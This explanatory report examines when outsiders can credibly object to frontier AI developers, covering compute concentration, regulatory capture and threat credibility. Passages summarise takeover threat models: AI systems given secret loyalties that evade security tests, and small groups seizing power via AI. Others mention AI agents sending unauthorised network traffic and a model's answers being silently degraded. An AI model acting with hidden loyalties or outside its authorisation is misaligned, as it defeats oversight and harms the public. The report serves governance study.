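# How Outsiders Can Credibly Object to Frontier AI Development

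## What makes an outside objection credible

A small number of companies train the most capable AI systems. They decide when to begin a training run (the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities), how to test the model and whether to release it. People outside these companies often disagree with those decisions. Researchers publish warnings, residents object at council meetings and governments issue statements, but in most cases the company can carry on. Writers on AI governance, political theory and bargaining have each studied when an outside objection can change what a powerful organisation does.

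In early November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban "superintelligence", meaning technology that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself autonomously. Council member Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city could not currently enforce it, since experts disagree about where the threshold lies. About two weeks later Mayor Kerry Thomson announced a veto. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she wanted to know how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them and what enforcement would require. She also worried that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity.

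Suppose the same council hears of one training run at a company in another state and wants it halted. A university scientist and a foreign ministry are also worried about it. The city would have to confirm that the run existed, find someone able to judge it, and find a power that applies to a company with no premises there. The scientist may understand the danger better than anyone at city hall, but works from published material and has no official to appeal to. The ministry has diplomats, and perhaps a market the company wants to sell in, but no right to see the company's records.

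### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Because that level changes as the technology advances, legislators usually want a measurable threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, therefore covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill describes heavier duties for developers that also have over $500 million in annual revenue.

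An outsider is anyone without authority inside a developer, including citizens, researchers, civil groups, courts, regulators, customers, and local and foreign governments. An objection is a reasoned demand that a developer stop, delay or change something it is doing or plans to do.

An outside objection is credible when the developer has reason to believe both that it is informed and that ignoring it will leave the developer worse off. Standing is a recognised right to bring an objection to a body that must answer it; in court, it means the right to sue. Leverage is the power to make a developer worse off for ignoring an objection, though the developer still decides whether to proceed. A veto is the power to stop a project whatever the developer decides, whether one actor holds it or a set number must act together.

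### Five conditions

To object credibly, an outsider needs information, competence, standing, leverage and protection. This list is a working tool made for this report. It draws on several literatures, but nobody has tested it as a theory.

| Condition | What the objector needs | How an objection fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowledge of what the developer is doing, in time to act on it | The city learns of the run from the announcement of the finished model |
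| Competence | The ability to judge what the information means | The ministry obtains the developer's test results and employs nobody who can tell a good test from a poor one |
| Standing | A body that must answer the objection | The scientist sends a careful critique and no one has to reply |
| Leverage | A way to make refusal costly | A city fines the developer an amount too small to affect its plans |
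| Protection | Safety from retaliation | A researcher who relies on the developer for access to its models drops a damaging finding |

Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. The UK's AI Security Institute has competence and some information but almost no leverage. It employs specialists who test frontier models, and some developers have let it do so before release. But Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes or block a release it considers unsafe, and that developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time.

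Rost finds fewer outside checks where developers govern themselves through voluntary commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguard commitments for its models, and outside observers thought the revision weakened several of them. No external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. The absence of such a body is a more straightforward factual claim than Rost's wider ratings of governance arrangements, which he acknowledges are one analyst's judgments and which another analyst might change in places.

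Rost takes his test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who asks whether outsiders can observe an agent's conduct (information), whether the agent must justify it to a competent body (debate), and whether that body can impose consequences (judgment). Debate corresponds to standing, and judgment to leverage. Bovens's test does not treat competence or protection separately because it assumes a competent forum is already in session. An objector must first reach that forum with a sound case and without losing their livelihood.

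Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give a rival list in *Who Can Say No?*: authority, information, independence, accountability and time. Their list is for the person who has the power to stop a system, which most outsiders lack. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its systems, records and staff. That would improve outsiders' information a good deal, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that no laboratory has yet described who outside the company could stop anything.

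They are right to include time, because it matters when someone gets information as well as whether they get it. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from the company's own AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. If people with full access took two months to understand what they had seen, outsiders who depend on published reports should expect to learn of most problems after the relevant decision has been made.

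Protection from retaliation is the condition objectors most easily overlook. According to CalMatters' digest, SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose certain information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or designated people inside the company. This helps outsiders indirectly, since some of what they know comes from staff. But it doesn't protect a university scientist, whom a developer can punish by closing an account or ending a research partnership.

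### Being consulted and being able to contest

Developers do consult the public. Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, distinguish such consultation from the ability to contest a decision. In a consultation, the company chooses whom to ask, what to ask and whether to act on the answers. Interview studies they cite found that commercial laboratories sought quick, narrow input and seldom involved the public in deciding what to build or which problems to address.

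Contestation, in the sense used here, includes the challenges that citizens bring against political decisions through courts and ombudsmen. The challenger chooses the subject, which may be one the company left off the agenda, and the prospect of a challenge gives those in power a reason to stay responsive. A developer that invites a scientist to comment on its safety policy has consulted her, but she can contest the training run only if an institution will take up her complaint even when the developer would rather it didn't.

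Cohen and Suzor name three requirements for public contestability. People need to be able to organise, so that they can pool money and expertise and press a common demand. Powers need to be divided among many semi-autonomous actors, inside and outside the company, who check one another. And the public needs independent sources of information, so that it doesn't have to rely solely on the company's account of how its systems behave.

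Independent information appears on both lists. The separation of powers would create the bodies that give an objector standing and leverage, and Cohen and Suzor add that people who act as internal checks need security against arbitrary dismissal, which is a form of protection. Organisation has no counterpart among the five conditions, but it supports several of them. A professional association can afford experts that a lone scientist cannot, and it is harder for a developer to punish. Rollo also appealed to organisation when he defended the Bloomington ordinance. He imagined "a quilt work of hundreds of cities" with the same law, which would force legislators at higher levels to take up the subject. Cohen and Suzor's list describes a system in which the public can challenge decisions, while the five conditions describe one objector's position on one occasion.

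Their best example of the system at work is the exposure of Australia's "robodebt" scheme, a government program that was unlawful and full of errors. No single channel was enough to expose it; it took direct complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission. A private developer faces fewer of these channels than a government department does, so the example supports their argument for having many channels more than it supports optimism about the existing ones.

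They are also wary of vetoes that require no justification, arguing that a body that can simply overrule another has little formal incentive to explain itself. In late 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving clear and persuasive reasons, then gave way when investors and staff pressed for his return. The episode also suggests that a formal veto has little force when investors and staff can undo it within days.

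### When a developer will believe it

The word "credible" here comes from the theory of threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling started from the premise that a threat works only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out. Some threats are easy to believe because the threatener would want to carry them out anyway. A threat is harder to believe when carrying it out would hurt both sides, because once it has failed to deter, the threatener has no reason left to go through with it. An opponent who sees this in advance will ignore the threat.

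The developer's side of the matter fits in one line. Let *b* be what the developer expects to gain by going ahead with the run, and *c* the cost that the objector can impose. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance that it will bear that cost if it goes ahead, and *q* its estimate of the chance that it will bear the cost even if it halts. A purely self-interested developer then has reason to halt only if

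(*p* − *q*) × *c* > *b*.

Part of Bloomington's difficulty was *c*. Rollo said that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would not matter. A year of such fines comes to $912,500, less than 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. Even if the fine were certain, it would not change the developer's decision.

Memphis, Tennessee, can make a bigger threat, because xAI has built three very large data centres in its metropolitan area and wants to expand. In October 2026 the city council passed a 135-day pause on data centre development, while an 18-month version failed on a 6–6 tie (Mother Jones, *Memphis wants to be the “Digital Delta.” Its residents want to breathe*, 2026). The doubt here is about *p*, because the local chamber of commerce courts technology companies, a long pause would hurt xAI but also cost the city investment, and xAI could see from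 the tied vote how divided the council was about going further. The residents' main complaint was air pollution from the gas turbines that power the site. Their leverage is over land and construction, and it is unclear whether they could use it against a training run.

The *q* in the formula is easy to forget. Schelling noted that a threat of destruction may deter only if it carries an implicit promise to spare an opponent who complies. If campaigners would sue the developer whether or not it halted the training run, their threat to sue gives it no reason to halt.

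An objector can raise *p* by limiting their own later choices. Schelling's methods include staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. He also advised dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first few shows that the rest will follow. Visible loopholes and vague triggers weaken a threat because both sides will later want an excuse to avoid a painful outcome. Schelling therefore thought threats might have to be tied to overt acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones. "Vastly outperforming any human" is a poor trigger by this standard. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, made a similar complaint about the Bloomington ban, comparing it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" and asking, "How will we know?" A count of computing operations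 is a far better trigger, although it would catch some harmless runs and miss a dangerous one just below the threshold.

Small actors may be reassured that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out hurts them at least as much as the target, as the political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues in his lecture notes in *National Security Strategy* (2014). But Schelling remarked in *The Art of Commitment* that declaring an intention does not make it true, and that even a true declaration may not be believed.

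Schelling's theory explains only part of what happens when someone objects. It assumes that both sides calculate their advantage, which he admitted could produce either a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature. A developer also sometimes changes course because the objector is right. A warning that identifies a real fault needs less leverage behind it, so credibility also depends on the objector's information and competence.

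### One release, or development itself

An outsider who objects to a release is objecting to a particular model, with a release date and usually some test results to dispute. The developer can address the objection by fixing a fault, adding a safeguard or waiting. Objecting to development means holding that nobody should be training models of this kind, at least for now. The developer can't address that objection by fixing one model or keeping it off the market, because it may still use the model within the company (internal deployment). Bloomington's ban was an objection to development, and the council had already passed a resolution against research on artificial general intelligence that summer.

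A demand to halt a training run concerns a single project, but it comes before anyone can test the finished model, so the objector has to argue from forecasts and earlier models. But an objector who waits for firmer evidence may be too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of which have already made it hard to avoid.

Strategists distinguish deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting an act, from compellence, which aims to make them stop or reverse one. An objection raised halfway through a run has to compel. By then the developer has paid for much of the computing, so the remaining cost is lower and the net gain from going ahead (*b* in the formula) is larger. Schelling observed that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before the threat is made. A developer that starts its runs in secret gets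 this defence whether or not it intends to.

Objectors to development also face the problem, described by Rosenbacke and colleagues, that each company can slow only its own work. A halt at one developer may therefore mostly benefit its rivals. How serious this is depends on how many rivals there are and what they control.

### Three meanings of concentration

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean that few organisations develop the leading models, that few supply them to users, or that few people decide what the systems do. The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* argues that each of these can be true without the others. A handful of developers might license their models to thousands of suppliers, or publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Even where a few companies both develop and supply the models, millions of customers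 may choose the tasks. The essay judges that development is becoming concentrated and that supply is consolidating, while control looks more diffuse.

A commenter replied that the three form a chain of dependence in which whoever holds the models or the hardware can cut everyone else off, and probably would in a crisis. The essay's author answered that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' payments and leaves them wide discretion, which contracts and law could further protect. The author also conceded that control might look dispersed until a test showed that it had been central all along.

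The commenter has the stronger argument about training runs. Customers who decide what a model writes or calculates for them have no say in whether the developer trains the next one. Portland, Oregon, is considering a yearlong moratorium on AI software, which OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026) describes as an attempt to slow the local government's reliance on the technology. The city can make that decision alone, but developers would still be free to train what they like. The author's point about revenue still matters to an objector, since customers have some leverage over a company that depends on them if enough of them act together.

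## Why concentration among a few developers is said to weaken outside checks

A few companies own most of the computing power for AI, make most of the best-known models and employ many of the people who understand them. Many writers think this makes outside objections easier to ignore, but they propose different mechanisms. Disclosure records, interviews and news reports support some of these mechanisms, while others rest largely on forecasts of what future systems could do.

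### How concentrated AI development is

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and five American companies own most of the world's supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. (Another Epoch AI post puts the share at about two-thirds, and the underlying data miss some chips.) These companies are often called hyperscalers, after the size of the data centres they run. Google alone holds around 25 per cent of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

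Owning chips is different from training frontier models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from hyperscalers. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational supply, by an Epoch AI estimate. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta was probably less than half. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

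Companies also make nearly all the notable models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list is selected by hand, and models can also qualify through historical significance or frequent citation, so it gives only a rough picture of the frontier.

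Accounts of where specialists go to work are less consistent. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. But Stanford HAI finds that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia, reversing a decade-long trend. Companies may still hire most new graduates, but their share no longer seems to be growing.

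Outsiders have difficulty establishing the cost of a frontier training run because several of the largest developers no longer disclose how long they train a model or on how much data. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of industry influence, quotes an economist at a US think tank who mentioned "billion-dollar training runs" in passing. This is only an order of magnitude, but costs on that scale help to explain why universities have almost disappeared from the list of notable models.

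Control can also be concentrated inside a company. In May 2026, Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in Mint about the governance of three developers that were preparing to sell shares to the public or considering it. SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, proposed to give Musk and other insiders shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones. Musk would have a clear voting majority, so an outsider who won over the ordinary shareholders would still have to persuade him. SpaceX also planned to use exemptions that let a "controlled company" do without an independent board or compensation committee.

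OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove its directors, but the two boards overlap heavily, and many of their members joined after Sam Altman's reinstatement in 2023. At Anthropic, a trust of independent experts can elect a majority of directors over time. Its trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the chief executive on appointments, and a supermajority of shareholders can dissolve the trust without its consent. Whitehead calls the trust an "advisory guardrail". That seems too dismissive of a body that can elect most of the board, though the trust might not survive a serious quarrel with the main investors.

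### Outsiders cannot see the best models

A developer decides what to publish about a model, and it may use the model internally before anyone outside knows the model exists. Outside researchers then study an older or more restricted version. If they find a fault, the developer can reply that its current model behaves differently. The researchers cannot check this, so their objection fails even if it is correct.

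Developers disclose less than they used to. In 2025 they released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code and made that code open source for only 4, according to Stanford HAI. In 2020 about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing parameter counts (a measure of a model's size), dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. It has since fallen to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

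It is less clear that concentration is to blame. The average score rose by 21 points in one year when a few companies already dominated the field, so dominant companies can evidently disclose more when they want to or are pressed to. A developer also has good reason to hide its methods from close rivals, and still would in a more crowded market.

Missing training code is also an imperfect measure of what an objector can find out. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an interface that lets outsiders send requests and study the responses. Such access is often enough to show that a released model gives dangerous instructions, but it doesn't reveal what went into the training or what the company is running internally.

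### The people able to judge the models work for the developers

Developers can offer specialists high pay and access to computing power that universities and public agencies can't match. As specialists accept, the agencies and civil groups they leave become less able to judge a developer's claims and must rely more on the developer to explain them. Eventually people may treat a job at a developer as the mark of expertise and discount critics who don't work for one.

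Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described the later stages of this process. In seven of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned the influence that companies gain from technical or social status. One interviewee said that executives opposed to regulation dismiss experts outside the industry as "old" and out of date. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared the experience to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

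Press coverage may reinforce the effect. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that technology company representatives supplied 67 per cent of the quotations in the New York Times's AI coverage, and civil society 6 per cent. Journalists tended to call the company representatives "experts" and the civil society representatives "sceptics".

The recent growth in academic hiring is the main evidence against this mechanism, and the UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit capable testers if it pays for them. A legislature also shouldn't simply discount industry experts. The former staffer recalled a cryptocurrency hearing where a company's witnesses, who were former senior officials, mixed useful information with points that suited their employer.

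The expertise an objector needs depends on the objection. Residents of Memphis can document pollution from gas turbines without knowing how a language model works. Arguing that a planned training run is too dangerous to begin requires much scarcer knowledge, so the concentration of specialists at a few developers weakens outside checks more in such cases.

### Critics, evaluators and governments depend on the developers

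Specialists who stay outside the companies often still depend on them. An evaluator needs access to a model before its release, and an academic may need computing power or a grant. Both know that the developer can withdraw this support, so they may soften their conclusions or choose questions they can answer with the access they have.

Hatheway gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from developers it works with, while organisations without such relationships often can't get full access. The US government has a similar problem. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

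The dependence extends to research and public administration. Wei and colleagues report that academics who lack large-scale computing resources tend to do work that is useful to whoever provides them. One of their interviewees said that some government posts have no public funding or require outside funding, which companies can supply. Birhane and colleagues write that governments depend deeply on large technology companies for their digital infrastructure. A government in this position may hesitate to antagonise a supplier.

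This evidence shows that developers could apply pressure. It is harder to establish a case in which they did so and a finding changed. METR publishes its results even though it depends on developers. Wei and colleagues presented their study at a conference on AI, ethics and society, and Birhane and colleagues presented theirs at one on fairness and accountability. Birhane and colleagues list both conferences among those with large technology companies as major sponsors, yet both accepted papers critical of the industry.

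Funding can influence a field even when nobody changes their mind. As the former congressional staffer pointed out, a company can support people who already sincerely agree with it. Its money helps them publish more and travel to more hearings than their critics. An objector may therefore be badly outnumbered even if no researcher has been corrupted.

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves rent most of their computing power from large cloud companies, so a provider could seriously harm either developer by withdrawing it. But Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's main backers, so they have little reason to do this for an outsider.

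### Wealth buys political influence

A developer with large revenues can hire lobbyists, finance candidates and recruit former officials. If legislators then weaken or drop a rule that would have created a right to a hearing or a power to impose penalties, objectors enter any later dispute without that standing and leverage.

Birhane and colleagues report that Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 elections. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg backed new super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PACs' backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies" ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Meta has also run a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign that presents data centres as a benefit to farming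 towns in Iowa and New Mexico.

Lobbying gives companies more regular contact with officials. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. That year, industry accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission.

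These figures establish that companies get more of officials' time than their critics do, but more evidence is needed to show that the companies have captured a regulator. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture, in which an industry acquires regulation and has it run for its own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially open to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. This definition excludes bad laws that legislators would have passed anyway and lobbying that fails.

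Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research institutes, think tanks and foundations. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each participant a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (including lobbying) in 13, influence over academia in 10 and information management in 9.

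Most interviewees feared that AI rules would be too weak, or that there would be none at all. Some pointed to efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for advanced ones. They also mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Critics of AI regulation often warn that leading companies want strict rules to keep out competitors, but only three interviewees discussed the use of policy to affect competition, and one of them thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run already costs so much.

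Yet most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. The interviews are good evidence of how well-placed observers believed influence worked at the time. They can't show how often it changed a law, partly because no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing regulations on general-purpose AI. The count for each channel also depends on whom the researchers reached, and perhaps on the table participants had in front of them.

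Birhane and colleagues analyzed 100 news articles using a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms that a group of seven experts had drawn up over ten months. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The researchers took 25 of the articles from a collection that experts had gathered and sampled the other 75 from Reuters articles published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

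The articles studied contained 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common category was efforts to frame the public debate, followed by evasion of the law, which included outright disregard of existing laws and strained readings of them. The most common justification for resisting rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape at 15 per cent.

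The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles that experts had collected but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Neither figure measures how much lobbying took place, because much of it happens in private and a news agency reports only part of the rest. The coding also required considerable judgment. Working independently, the two readers of each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then resolved their differences by discussion.

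The taxonomy also covers more than capture in the stricter sense. A company may break copyright law and harm the public without influencing any regulator, or complain of unfair rules without changing them. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and interpretive, and say that it does not measure the extent of capture or establish its causes. The taxonomy is most useful as a list of things to investigate. To show capture in a particular case, an investigator would need to trace a company's request through successive drafts of a law and explain why legislators would not have made the change anyway.

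### Automated research leaves less time and fewer people to refuse

As AI systems do more of the work of designing and testing their successors, developers may produce new models more quickly. Suppose a developer takes nine months to plan and train a model, and outsiders need six months to learn of the plan, study it and get a hearing. The hearing then comes three months before the model is finished. If automation cuts the developer's time to four months, the hearing comes two months after the model is finished, even though the outsiders have as much information and expertise as before.

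Automation could also weaken a check inside the company. A developer that depends on scarce engineers has to worry that they will resign, refuse a task or tell someone outside. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a parallel argument about states. A government needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it, so it has to avoid antagonising them or the people they come from. If AI systems did their work, the government would have less reason to be careful. The paper adds that advanced surveillance could let a state predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect.

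The analogy between armies and companies is imperfect. Engineers can refuse more easily than soldiers because they can usually find another job without risking prison, but a company can also replace its engineers more easily than a state can replace its army. Staff don't always side with outside critics either. OpenAI's employees helped reverse the board's removal of Altman.

The gain in speed may also be smaller than the example assumes, because experiments need chips and electricity, and automated researchers can't immediately supply more of either. Objectors can use AI too, perhaps to read a long safety report in an afternoon, but they will find it harder to speed up courts or legislatures. Even a modest acceleration would therefore favour the developer.

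### A group with far stronger AI could override resistance

The most serious version of the concern is that a small group could use AI to take power from everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. Someone who tries to seize a state illegitimately normally needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.
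2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those people, including military work.
3. A few leaders could gain control of such AI without the consent of the wider public.
4. Nobody else would have comparable systems, or notice the danger, in time to stop them.

If all four hold, a very small group could carry out a coup, even in an established democracy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which leaders might gain this control. A head of government or military commander could replace personnel with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Leaders of an AI project could give a system a secret loyalty that security tests miss and that takes effect only after the armed forces have adopted the system. Or a few officials could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025)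 uses a hypothetical case that begins similarly to show where oversight would be missing. In it, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually turn it to their own ends.

The need for human cooperation is the best-supported step, for the reasons *Gradual Disempowerment* gives about soldiers and police. Whether AI could replace that cooperation depends on the task. Planning, persuasion and hacking happen largely through computers, but holding a capital city takes weapons and vehicles. A developer's executives could not command these unless a state had already automated much of its military or the company had built its own force. Either would take time and be hard to hide completely, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

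It is easier to imagine a few people holding control through AI systems that are openly loyal to them than through systems that are secretly loyal. A president who wants obedient systems could order them through official channels, and the obstacle would be anyone with the authority to refuse. A secret loyalty would have to escape the notice of colleagues and testers. The secrecy described earlier makes that more plausible, because a loyalty is easier to hide in a company where few people can inspect the training process.

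The claim that nobody could respond in time is the most doubtful at present. OpenAI uses only a modest share of the world's AI computing power and has several well-resourced rivals. A developer that rents its chips also needs the owner to keep them running. These limits apply less to Google, which owns its chips and designs most of them. They could also weaken for every developer if automated research turned a lead of a few months into a much larger one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or company could make a temporary advantage permanent, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation while it had the influence.

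The chance of a coup therefore depends on several uncertain conditions all being met. But a developer could gain from the same advantages without overthrowing a government. With exclusive access to a much stronger system, it could prepare better legal arguments than its critics, or find weaknesses in a proposed rule before the regulator did. Outsiders could keep all their formal rights and still lose disputes more often. This milder outcome is considerably more likely than a coup because it requires only a lead in useful abilities.

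Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the strongest systems more widely, and having governments buy from several independent suppliers. Having more developers would make exclusive access less likely, but it would do little to stop a head of government from ordering loyal systems from a developer willing to build them.

### Are a few large companies easier to regulate?

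Some people conclude from the same figures that concentration strengthens outside checks. A regulator can identify five companies, station staff at each and learn how they work. Large developers have offices, data centres and revenues that a court can reach. They also rely on a few suppliers, such as TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes almost every leading AI chip. If hundreds of organisations could train frontier models, a regulator might not know who they were.

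CAISI's experience supports this up to a point. Hatheway reports that by May 2026 it had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These are most of the leading American developers. But the agreements are voluntary, so they show how easily a government can approach a small number of companies and are little evidence of whether it can compel them.

The reply is strongest on the problem of hidden models. A government with legal power to inspect could examine a few developers much more easily than a large, changing population of them. That power would also make evaluators less dependent on developers, who could no longer punish a critical report by withdrawing access. Early notice of large training runs would recover some of the time lost to automation. Inspectors could also look for secret loyalties and check who has privileged access to unreleased systems,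 but they would offer little protection if the government itself wanted those systems for a coup.

Having fewer companies helps much less with the shortage of independent experts. A regulator of five developers needs a smaller staff than a regulator of fifty, but it still has to recruit from the same pool of experts as the companies it inspects.

The reply is weakest on political influence. Companies in a small group can coordinate more easily, and each gains more from a favourable rule, so each has more reason to pay for lobbying. Their prominence does make them a target for voters, and Birhane and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But the case for concentration assumes a regulator with the power and the will to act, and the companies are spending heavily to influence the legislators who would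 have to create that regulator.

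## Spreading capability or spreading the right to object

People who doubt that legislators will ever create a strong regulator can try to make the leading companies less dominant instead. They can help more companies train frontier models, press developers to release open-weight models, or pay for public computing centres where universities could train their own models. Others would leave frontier development with a few companies and let many more people object to what those companies do.

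Both groups want to distribute power, one by spreading capability and the other by spreading the right to object. A new frontier developer in Europe would give customers another supplier, but it would give the residents of Memphis no more say over the next training run. A right to object would give those residents some say, though they would still rely on the same few companies for the technology.

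### The case for more builders

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues for wider access to frontier AI. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he objects that a handful of private companies now decide who may work on the best systems and what research they may do. He proposes a "research commons", funded by public and philanthropic money, that would give researchers from many institutions frontier-scale computing power. He thinks this would make AI safer, because medicine and aviation improved when capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

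Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. It would therefore be a weak competitor, but it could still be very useful to objectors because it would employ specialists who don't depend on a developer for their income. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends public AI infrastructure for a similar reason, along with independent oversight bodies that have subpoena power. A government could therefore spread both capability and the right to object at the same time.

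One of Konwinski's examples supports objection at least as well as it supports diffusion. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers criticised the policy and the company reversed it. As far as Konwinski's account shows, the critics succeeded by complaining in public, without a frontier model of their own. But Anthropic probably lost little by dropping the policy, and a company would lose much more by abandoning a training run that costs billions.

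His main historical example is the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them without permission. This is good evidence that openness encourages innovation, but weaker evidence that it keeps power dispersed, because Google, Amazon and Meta grew on the open internet and now own much of the world's AI computing power.

The case for diffusion is stronger in countries that cannot train frontier models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips AI needs. For most other countries, a downloaded model is one of the few kinds of AI they can run and adapt on their own terms.

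### Freedom to use and power over others

Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, doubts that giving more people a technology gives them more power over it. Using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he argues that someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like but no power over how anyone else uses it. "Democratising" AI can mean letting many people use it or letting them decide together how developers design and deploy it. Shevlane points out that the two can conflict, because users can no longer enforce a common rule about a model once its developer has published it.

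He also doubts that weaker people benefit most from wide access. If handcuffs became available to everyone, the police would still be the ones with legal authority to make arrests. An employer can install AI surveillance of its staff, but an employee can't use the same system on the boss.

Shevlane favours structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls who uses it and for what. He concedes that this leaves the decisions with companies that have a commercial interest in them, but answers that governments or independent civil bodies could set the rules of access. The proposal therefore relies on outside authority, and people turn to diffusion because that authority is missing.

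His argument is about using AI, and it applies less well to building it. A company that can train a competing model gives customers leverage over the first developer, since they can go elsewhere. Customers can use that leverage to get lower prices or better privacy. They are less likely to use it to get restraint, because a developer that holds back its strongest model may lose them to one that doesn't.

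### Open-weight release as a check

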